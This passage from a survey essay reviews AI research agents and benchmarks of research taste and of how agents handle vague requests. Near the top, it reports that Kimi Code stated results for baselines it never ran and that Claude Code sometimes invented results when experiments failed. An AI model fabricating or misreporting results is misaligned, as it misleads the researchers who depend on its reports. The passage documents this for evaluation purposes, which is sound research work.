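| Average number of experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same on average as human submissions to ICLR, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the reviewer hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to 100 accepted ICLR papers and 5.34 to 100 rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points, whereas the gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

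The mismatches with code and results arose in execution and reporting. Kimi Code, for example, sometimes reported results for comparison methods it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed.

The lack of evidence has more than one cause. Codex planned few experiments and often presented its work as a pilot study, so its problem began with formulation. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but failed to carry out many of them. This was a failure of formulation as well as execution, because the agents knew their hardware and time limits when they wrote their plans. Faster hardware did not help Codex, whose score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, when it used a more powerful machine to repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs.

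The instructions may be partly responsible. The auditors counted the use of a single random seed, instead of several, as a sign of too little evidence, but the guidelines had told agents to use the same fixed seed for every method. The agents also tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their own literature reviews mentioned newer ones. This is a fault of operationalization, because a claim to beat existing methods depends on which methods are in the comparison.

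ResearchArena provides less evidence about whether the questions were worth asking. The human auditors could check a number against a results file, but they left novelty to the automated reviewers because they considered it subjective.

### Policy questions in economics

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, or APE, produces economics papers about the effects of public policies. David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. According to the lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code generates ideas, fetches public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper, while other models rank the ideas and review the drafts. People still limit the choice of question. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), a Big Muddy blog post about the project, says that someone first specifies a policy area, a method, a period for the data and an appetite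 for risk.

The papers then compete in a tournament with human-written papers from two leading economics journals. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares two papers at a time on criteria such as the novelty of the question and the credibility of the method. The human papers win about 83% of their matches against AI papers.

In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 AI papers from APE with 41 human papers to find out whether the AI papers fell short in their ideas or their execution. A language model isolated each paper's idea by condensing the abstract and introduction into a paragraph about the question, approach and intended contribution. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional, which averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. Execution scores, which Gemini assigned on a scale from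 1 to 5, were much closer, averaging 4.38 for human papers and 3.84 for AI papers.

The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes 71% of the total difference to ideas, which matches 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90). That calculation assumes that a standard deviation of idea quality matters as much as one of execution quality, which may not be true. The comparison also favours the human ideas, because the models had learned to predict which ideas reach prestigious journals and the human papers had all appeared in such journals. A random sample of economists' ideas would presumably have done worse.

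Li also found that 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human ones. This method compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Li suggests that APE's search for policy changes favours this method and narrows the range of questions. But if people specify the method at the start, they may be responsible for some of the narrowing.

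A larger analysis, *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), points to a related limit. AI papers did better in the tournament when they were in crowded areas of the literature, while human papers showed no such pattern. Zampa measured crowding for 981 of APE's first 1,000 papers by turning each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and comparing it with its 100 nearest neighbours among about 1.67 million economics abstracts.

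Agents may formulate questions best where people have already formulated many similar ones. The model judge may also prefer familiar topics, but then the human papers should show the same pattern. There were only 41 human papers, so a weak relationship could easily have been missed, and Zampa calls the result suggestive. Li and Zampa both relied on models for their scores. APE's organizers planned a human evaluation after the first 1,000 papers.

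### Starting from a goal, a dataset or a hypothesis

Other systems, such as Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, give the scientist a more definite role. The scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints. AI agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament, and the scientist then decides which ones to test in the laboratory. A goal such as finding an existing drug that might work against a certain leukaemia already contains much of the question and a rough standard of success.

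AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes a dataset from a researcher, proposes hypotheses about it, tests them and uses the results to decide what to investigate next. Its search rewards surprise, measured as how much a language model's probability estimate for a hypothesis changes once it is given the test result. For example, the hypothesis that a gene is linked to survival gets a large reward if the estimate rises from 20% to 90%, but little if it rises from 85% to 90%.

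Surprise gives AutoDiscovery an objective without anyone having to write a question. But surprise is a proxy for scientific interest, and an error in the data or a misleading correlation can be just as surprising as a discovery. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that when Ai2 worked with cancer researchers at Providence Swedish in Seattle, AutoDiscovery found hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. The system became much more useful once the researchers contributed their expertise.

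Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) deliberately leave the research idea to people in *pAI/MSc*. They argue that no metric available in the short term captures novelty, correctness and lasting scientific value together, so a machine has nothing suitable to maximize. Their system takes a researcher's hypothesis about machine-learning theory and aims to produce a draft paper with no more than ten human interventions. They estimate that the same work often takes about a thousand prompts with ordinary chatbots and coding agents.

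### Who decides what

| System | Topic | Question | Metric | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template mode | People | Machine, within the template | Mostly people, through the code | People, through limits on time and runs |
| The AI Scientist, open-ended mode | People | Machine | Machine | People, through stage rules and a budget |
| ResearchArena | People | Machine | Machine, under human guidelines | People, through fixed stages and a budget |
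| APE | People choose the policy area | Machine | Machine, after people specify a method | Model reviewers, in stages people designed |
| AI co-scientist | Scientist | Scientist sets the goal, machine proposes hypotheses | Model judges rank the hypotheses, scientist designs the laboratory test | Scientist |
| AutoDiscovery | Scientist, through the dataset | Machine | People chose surprise as the reward, machine designs each test | People, through a search budget |
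| pAI/MSc | Scientist | Scientist | Machine, with human steering | Machine can pause and ask the scientist |

The AI Scientist can fairly be called "end-to-end" if the work begins with an idea and ends with a manuscript. All six of Tie and colleagues' stages fall between those two points. In every system in the table, people choose the topic before the first stage, if only by supplying a dataset. People also chose the overall standard for a good result, whether it was a conference's reviewing guidelines, a tournament's criteria or a measure of surprise.

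The AI Scientist's open-ended mode, ResearchArena, APE and AutoDiscovery turn a broad topic or a dataset into a definite question with little or no human help, and several of them also choose their own measures. But a system that can choose any question within a theme can pick one that suits the datasets it has, so these pipelines have not really had to operationalize a fixed aim that someone else already holds, such as finding out whether a particular chatbot is honest.

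*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI and human choices more directly. The study gave automated researchers a research context comparable to that behind each of 152 papers ICLR had selected for talks, and examined how closely their decisions matched the human authors' in 456 attempts. The systems frequently failed to reach the key decisions. However, similarity to one paper is an imperfect standard, since two good researchers might well design different experiments to address the same gap in the literature.

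The decision to stop may be harder to hand over than the table suggests, because a budget can end a project without anyone judging whether it has answered its question. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that early versions of their system kept going long after the work was sufficient, and sometimes made it worse. The researchers behind the website AI as Normal Technology gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but could not judge when a problem was adequately solved.

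*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a newer system that decides for itself whether to continue, revise or end an experiment based on the evidence. The system also identified unreliable measurements in some of its trials. In one comparison, its developers recorded 5 problems in its work, compared with 11 to 27 for other autonomous systems. The trials covered only three kinds of research, and two of those, systems optimization and benchmark-driven machine learning, came with a measurable objective.

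## Choosing which question is worth asking

An AI scientist pipeline can turn a broad topic into a testable question, but the question may not be worth answering. Researchers have begun to test how well models judge this, which requires a standard for what makes a question good. Most take the standard from people's choices, such as which proposals experts prefer, what a field went on to publish, or which journal accepted a paper. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided needing such a standard in TasteVal by fixing the research problem in advance.

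### Questions and designs in political science

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models' research proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and one of Hall's former advisers. Its benchmark, SnyderBench, covers 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then tried 15 times to propose a causal study of American politics. Together, the models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

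Graders compared a model's proposal with a condensed Snyder paper without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models, and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who were not very familiar with Snyder's work. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody knew the answer yet, which study would teach more about an important question or mechanism.

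The models' designs improved abruptly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 lost, but almost every one released since then has won. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule exposes some people to a policy and not others. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons.

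The questions improved much less. No model released before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons on the value of the question, and no OpenAI model did, regardless of release date. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model whose questions did significantly better than Snyder's, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some lower-end models. On the face of it, these results support Csikszentmihalyi's view that finding problems is a separate ability from solving them.

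The age of Snyder's papers may explain part of the gap. Many are decades old, and methods for causal inference have since advanced, so a current model can beat an old design by applying current standards. Age probably favours Snyder on the questions, because the papers are highly cited and cover subjects that political scientists have come to consider important. Graders may recognize such a subject even when they try to forget the answer. Hall and Myers would like to repeat the test with Snyder's unpublished ideas.

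A more serious problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether quality is a meaningful concept here, or whether a good question is a "relational good", something people value because a person created it. The comparison was blind, which is evidence against the second idea unless the graders could guess who had written each question. The disagreement is also hard to reconcile with the models' losses, since each model would win about half the time if the verdicts were random. Perhaps the human graders share a weak preference that shows up only in the average, or the model judges agree with one another more than the human graders do.

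### How far experts agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) dealt with disagreement by looking for cases where experts do agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have motivated 93 human-written proposals for AI safety research. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

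Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of judgments made with strong confidence but only 49% of all judgments, so discussion did not increase agreement overall.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. They combined scores from different people to get this estimate, because for many pairs no second researcher had rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

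Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. No other model clearly beat chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was free to reason for longer. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 pairs right.

In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but they did so anyway, and their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. This tendency is a drawback in problem formulation, because the best response to a poor question is sometimes to replace it.

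The 77% figure is also weak evidence about harder choices, where researchers are unsure or see only a small difference. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, somebody had misread a proposal or both had found it confusing, which more careful reading or writing could fix. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments might settle some of these. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability (how feasible the work is) differently, which more evidence would not necessarily resolve.

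Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compared models' choices with the preferences of each paper's authors, who knew the project best. They took 19 recent machine-learning papers and paired future directions the authors had recommended with plausible ones from similar papers, making 80 pairs. Eight models chose from each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Depending on the model, they picked the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%.

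Many of these disagreements were systematic. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently rejected the authors' direction, often in favour of scaling up a result or extending it to new settings. Trehan and Chopra do not assume the authors were right, so they treat this as a difference in preference. In a small pilot, ten people saw each pair in only one order and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

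A higher score on this test would not necessarily mean better judgment. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in wording to the project description. A program that always chose the closer option would therefore match the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did.

### Matching what a field goes on to publish

A test can also use what researchers do instead of what they say they prefer. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then compared the agents' proposals, which numbered more than 90,000, with papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

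In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues measure the overlap between the sources cited in each proposal and each paper. They divide the number of works that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If a proposal cites 30 works and a paper cites 40, with 10 in common, the overlap is 10/60, or about 17%. They then match every proposal with its closest paper and every paper with its closest proposal, so a set of proposals scores well only if it also covers the range of sources the papers cite.

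The other comparison is between ideas. A language model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model judge then decides whether a proposal and a paper match under each heading. A match counts for more under headings where human papers rarely match each other. Each heading's weight is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper under it. For example, the weight is 2 if a quarter of human papers match and 4 if a sixteenth do.

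Human papers do not match one another very often either, so Zhong and colleagues express the results relative to the level of matching among human papers. The proposals averaged about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little. Training on 2026 papers did not seem to help either, since the two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than the four that may have been trained on those papers.

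Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models are better at finding directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. In one analysis, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with assigned topics covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers on automated research, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. The agents also matched the problems in human work much more often than the approaches.

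However, the same is true of people. Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and only 4% shared an approach. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human figure for both problems and approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched less than 2% of the problems. So the agents could find the right topics but were well short of the human level at arriving at the same problems within those topics.

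SnyderBench seems to show the opposite, since design was the models' strength there. Both results can be true, because IdeaTaste covers a different field, mostly tested small or inexpensive models, and gives a proposal no credit for an excellent approach unless somebody published something similar.

Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers score 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was larger for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. The proposals that resembled no 2026 paper had the lowest expected success (47), which Zhong and colleagues take as evidence that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

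That evidence is limited. The proposals without a counterpart trailed the human papers by 11 points in overall rating, the same gap as for those with one. The reviewers correctly labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, but they also mislabelled 39% of the human papers that way. And the papers described work that had already gone well enough to write up, a considerable advantage when judged on chance of success.

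The reviews also give a reason to doubt that matching later papers measures quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest, 46.9, close to the average for human papers. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but these two ratings are far apart.

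*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested stronger models with a game like Twenty Questions. The model under test tries to arrive at the idea of a recent paper it has not seen. It writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer, and a second model that has access to the paper picks the right one. The penalty for each question is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the first model gave the right answer. If it rated that answer 30% likely, the penalty is 1.7 bits, and if it gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance, the penalty is about 10.

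Across 87 papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of hints to reach the central idea. This implies about a 2⁻⁷⁰ chance, or one in 10²¹, of producing the idea without hints, though the true probability may be higher because the method gives only a lower bound. Claude Opus 5 needed an average of 72 bits. About 15 of these identified the field and type of contribution, and 44 went to keywords, so most of the help supplied specific concepts that the model had not guessed.

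Wen, Ma and Liang warn against reading such a tiny probability as a sign of poor ideas. There are many good ideas, so any particular one is unlikely. Human researchers would presumably also be very unlikely to write a stranger's next paper, but the study has no human comparison.

### Learning taste from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether models could learn from journals' past publication decisions. They divided journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige and reduced each article to a pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. The task was to predict an article's tier from its pitch. They fine-tuned several models (trained them further) on thousands of pitches labeled with the correct tier.

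Management was the only field in which people were also tested. The table gives the share of 120 pitches that each group put in the right tier.

| | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| 11 leading general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same editors and board members, by majority vote (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
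| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The winning model had only four billion parameters. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model's scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Fine-tuning one of the models through OpenAI cost about $10 per field.

The test somewhat favored the fine-tuned models, because they had seen thousands of examples of where one tier ends and the next begins, while the editors had only a rubric. The editors agreed moderately on which pitches were better but placed the boundaries between tiers differently. General-purpose models also had trouble with the boundaries, and six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. The general-purpose models did much better when they only had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 got 78.7% of these comparisons right, and GPT-4.1 got 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it. Gong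 and colleagues did not report a human score for this version of the task.

It is also unclear how much the models learned about the quality of questions. Editors accept or reject whole manuscripts, including the methods and results that the pitches leave out. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches further, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had evidently relied on details of the longer text. The same limits apply to Li's scores for ideas in economics, which also came from models trained on publication decisions.

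Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The version trained on older articles called about 50% too many pitches "exceptional". Gong and colleagues attribute this to journals becoming more selective, so the model would need regular retraining.

They propose using such models for triage, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. In the roughly one-tenth of cases where the models were most confident, their predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average. But if a journal or funder adopted this system, applicants would have a reason to write pitches that the model rates highly, and by Goodhart's law its predictions would probably become less informative.

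### Imitation and fashion

Each of these standards can give a high score to a question that isn't worth asking, or a low score to one that is.

| Standard | Could score too high | Could score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | A question close to the experts' own work | A question outside the experts' specialities |
| Later publication | An obvious next step that many groups are about to take | A question that nobody takes up for ten years |
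| Journal tier | A new variation on a topic that prestigious journals favour | An important question that suits a specialist journal |

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' past preferences, and some models showed signs of imitation, using shortcuts such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. These shortcuts can raise a model's score without improving its judgment, although a model that predicts a colleague's opinion would still be useful for quick feedback.

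The main worry with using later publication to judge research questions is that it may reward fashionable topics. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proposals that resemble later papers in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*. A proposal's score depends on the single most similar paper, so a proposal on a crowded topic has more chances to match one. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a surrogate for quality, not a full measure of it. In 60 comparisons with proposals derived from real papers, expert judges preferred the trained model's version 25 times, the human-derived version 25 times, and neither 10 times. But both versions answered a research question taken from the real paper, so the result is little evidence of how well the model chooses questions.

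*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) matched models' ideas with papers from the following 30 months and scored the ideas by those papers' citations and where they were published. Ideas that a model judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never materialize. That may be right, but a similar pattern would appear if some ideas were so new that nobody published anything like them within 30 months.

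Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citation counts to train one model to judge ideas and another to generate them. They regard citations as a research community's judgment. Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Trehan and Chopra make a similar objection to journal decisions, which they think reflect visibility and prestige more than quality.

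Matching also can't show that a model chooses better questions than the field does. A model that reproduced the field's choices perfectly would share its blind spots, and a better question than anyone had thought of would count as a miss. SnyderBench avoids this limit because graders can prefer a model's question to Snyder's, but they would need to recognize the value of that question before anyone has done the work.

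### Carrying out the ideas

Reviewers' judgments of a research idea can change once someone carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, written either by experts or by a language model, and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that there were 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and that each took roughly 100 hours. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher on expected effectiveness (6.00 against 4.83). Afterwards, they rated the human ideas slightly higher on effectiveness (4.78 against 4.13), though this difference is not statistically significant.

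*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used agents to test many more ideas on a smaller scale. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed cheap experiments that might show whether a direction deserved a larger study. Each model worked once as a single agent and once as a team, each time proposing five experiments, forecasting their results, and ranking them by how worthwhile they seemed. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three models audited the results.

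The auditors and a separate novelty check found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Most of the proposals built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The agents also tended to converge on the same ideas. For one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models listed the same experiment first.

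The agents' rankings added little. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke did not find that it was any better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals and could not search or access the code. The models could therefore produce worthwhile experiments but were not very good at identifying them.

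Counting successful predictions would have been a misleading way to measure value, because each agent set its own threshold for success. On one paper, four runs tested the same hypothesis and all found supporting evidence, but only three passed, because they had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and the fourth had set it at 8.

Kanke's experiments ran for at most 45 minutes on one chip, and the original paper had already narrowed the choice of question. Models also judged how valuable the results were, and Kanke notes that models tend to be too generous when judging whether proposals are sound.

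A fuller test would have people and models rank the same set of possible questions before any work began. Independent teams would then investigate all the questions, because if the low-ranked ones were dropped, nobody could discover that a rejected question was a good one. The teams would need similar skills and budgets, and they should not know the rankings. Judges would assess the findings without knowing who had favoured each question, then reassess them some years later, when it was clearer whether other work depended on them. They would also have to consider whether somebody else would soon have found the same thing.

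The human proposals behind TASTE were plans for one or two researchers to work for four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. If the 50 proposals in the benchmark are about the same size, carrying them all out would take 200 to 400 researcher-months and up to $3 million in computing. Agents could probably do much of the work for less money. The results would give judges better evidence than proposals do, but the judges could still disagree about how much a finding matters, as the researchers in TASTE did when they weighed importance against novelty.

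## From a vague request to a defined question and measure

Tests of research taste mostly start from questions already written down. Real requests are often less complete. "Find out whether home delivery of HIV drugs caught on" leaves open where, when and for which patients, and the person asking may not have noticed. Whoever takes on the work has to find out what the requester means and then choose what to measure.

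### How a request becomes a research brief

Deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report in answer to a request, often begin by rewriting the request. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, a developer guide to its o3 and o4-mini research models, an intermediate model in ChatGPT first asks the user about preferences, goals and constraints. The request and the user's answers are then rewritten as a longer, more detailed prompt for the model that does the research. Developers who connect to the research model directly have to build these steps themselves. Otherwise, the model starts searching at once and does not ask for missing information.

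*IDRBench*, a benchmark by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses an open-source workflow with a similar structure. A planner turns the request into a research brief, a supervisor splits the brief into subtasks, several researchers work on them, and a reporter writes up the findings. If the planner misreads the request, the error passes into every subtask.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what requests tend to leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work and reworded each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. Of these 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which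 criteria to compare. The participants shared only the questions that had failed the first time, so the percentages don't measure how common incomplete requests are.

### Ask, assume or carry on

Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the full and the shortened questions to DR Tulu, to Tongyi DeepResearch, and to GPT-5.4 equipped with DR Tulu's search tools. They did not tell the agents that a request might be incomplete. A model judge scored how well each report covered the requirements in the full question.

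The table shows what happened when a question had lost every kind of detail it contained. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the user | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–18.1% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Stated an assumption and went ahead | 12.6–51.0% | 7.6–32.6% | 6.0–18.0% |
| Showed no sign of noticing | 48.0–87.2% | 54.7–74.3% | 80.0–92.8% |
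| Fall in coverage score | 36–63% | 26–65% | 40–60% |

When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of runs on any benchmark.

One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly in any condition. A reader who checked such a report against its sources could therefore miss that it answered a different question.

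Part of the fall in coverage was unavoidable, since no one could have guessed the missing detail about tonsils. The coverage scores show how much the missing details mattered, but how often the agents asked for clarification is better evidence of how they handle ambiguity. The two measures can also conflict. If the judge gave a clarifying question almost no credit because it was not a report, GPT-5.4's coverage fell partly because it sensibly asked for clarification.

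In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more coverage than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents probably notice the gaps that are hardest to fill, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm. Stating an assumption also lets the requester see and correct it, a benefit the coverage score doesn't measure.

The agents may be able to recognize ambiguity even when they don't mention it. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models could often identify an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but that this rarely affected how they answered by default. Supplying retrieved documents made the models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a particular problem for deep research agents, which spend most of their time reading retrieved documents.

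### Whether asking helps

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, built 210 questions that search alone should not be enough to answer. For each, annotators paired an obscure answer with a better-known lookalike and described only what the two had in common. An agent could search, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer. GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 13.73% correct. When the models received the missing details at the start, the top score was 71.50%.

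Raising the limit from 5 to 20 rounds increased accuracy only from 14% to 20%, because the models asked hardly any more questions. Forcing them to ask before answering raised accuracy to 40%. Much of the failure therefore comes from asking too few questions, and the rest may come from asking unhelpful ones. The 13.73% does not estimate agents' accuracy on everyday requests, because Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without help.

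IDRBench comes closer to ordinary research requests. Feng and colleagues took 100 detailed requests, each paired with an existing report, and had a language model shorten them by 10% to 90%. Seven models then wrote reports from the shortened requests, with and without permission to ask questions. GPT-5.1 simulated the user and answered questions using the paired report, which the model writing the new report could not see. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of five measures of how closely the new report matches the paired one.

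Letting models ask questions raised the score by 6.39 points on average (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). The gains ranged from 3.37 points for GPT-5.1, which had the highest score without asking, to 10.96 for Llama 4 Maverick, which had the lowest. Reports improved in 74.4% of cases and got worse in 19.9%. Asking more questions did not reliably lead to larger gains. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 7.97 points with about one round of questions per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.43 with more than three.

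Questions helped most when asked early. In a trial on 30 of the tasks, Llama 4 Maverick gained 8.8 points when it could ask only during planning and 1.7 when it could ask only before writing the report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were 2.1 and 0.6. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) also found that Qwen DeepResearch's reports tended to be better when its clarifying questions were better, although an easy request might produce both.

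The models in IDRBench asked a question at the planning stage in 72% to 100% of tasks, far more often than the agents that Wen, Dong and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models, requests and instructions. In IDRBench, Feng and colleagues included a separate step in which the model weighs the benefit of a question against the disruption to the user. How often an agent asks therefore seems to depend heavily on whether its designers have told it that it may ask.

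The simulated user in IDRBench always had a finished report to consult, so it always had a definite aim. When two people answered the questions instead, the gain was similar (5.5 points, against 7.2 with the simulated user), but they covered only ten tasks. Someone with a vague aim may have no answer ready, or may change the aim after hearing the question, much as Simon's architect discovers requirements during the design. A benchmark that fixes the right report in advance cannot capture either case.

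### Leaving definitions for a person

A system can also write the question as precisely as it can and mark the terms it could not define. Gharat and Komiyama (2026) built the Structural Gap Hypothesis Agent (SGHA), which works this way, though it starts from a body of papers on a topic instead of a person's request. It runs on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to host locally.

The system reads up to 250 papers and breaks their claims into short statements, such as that a method *assumes* one condition or *fails under* another. It links these statements into a graph and searches for patterns that may indicate a gap, such as a method whose assumption conflicts with a setting discussed elsewhere. Several prompted roles argue for and against each gap. The system turns the gaps that survive this debate into research questions and broadens them, and a critic rejects any version that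 only sounds more ambitious.

Each remaining question goes into a template with fields for variables, objective, constraints, assumptions and success criterion. A further field lists ambiguities. One output, for instance, is about predicting what proteins do. Biologists arrange protein functions in a hierarchy, so that a specific function implies a more general one, but some statistical methods treat the labels as unrelated. The system wrote *P* for the correct probabilities and *Q* for a method's approximation, and asked under what conditions every approximation of this simpler kind would satisfy

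‖*P* − *Q*‖ > ε

where the left side is the distance between the two and ε is a threshold for failure. It then noted that "catastrophic failure" still needed a specific distance measure and threshold, and set a field called "requires human definition" to true.

The answer depends on those missing definitions. If ε is zero, any mismatch counts as failure, and if ε is large enough, nothing does. The template made the question look mathematical but left open how bad an approximation must be to matter to a biologist. The output does flag this gap, which a deep research agent often fails to do. But the flag appears because the template has a place for it, and Gharat and Komiyama did not test whether the system flags the terms an expert would.

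Five AI models from different companies judged 15 of SGHA's outputs alongside ideas from the second version of The AI Scientist, which ran on either the same small model or Claude Opus. The judges were not told which system had produced which text. They scored each text from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, some of which are in the table.

| | SGHA | AI Scientist, same model | AI Scientist, Claude Opus |
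|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of formulation | 5.99 | 4.55 | 5.84 |
| States its own ambiguities | 7.61 | 2.81 | 3.57 |
| Tied to specific sources | 7.43 | 5.11 | 2.97 |
| Well-posed | 5.77 | 3.53 | 4.88 |
| Clear definition of the problem | 6.77 | 5.59 | 7.15 |
| Technically specific | 5.89 | 4.72 | 6.95 |
| Focused scope | 5.36 | 5.73 | 6.19 |

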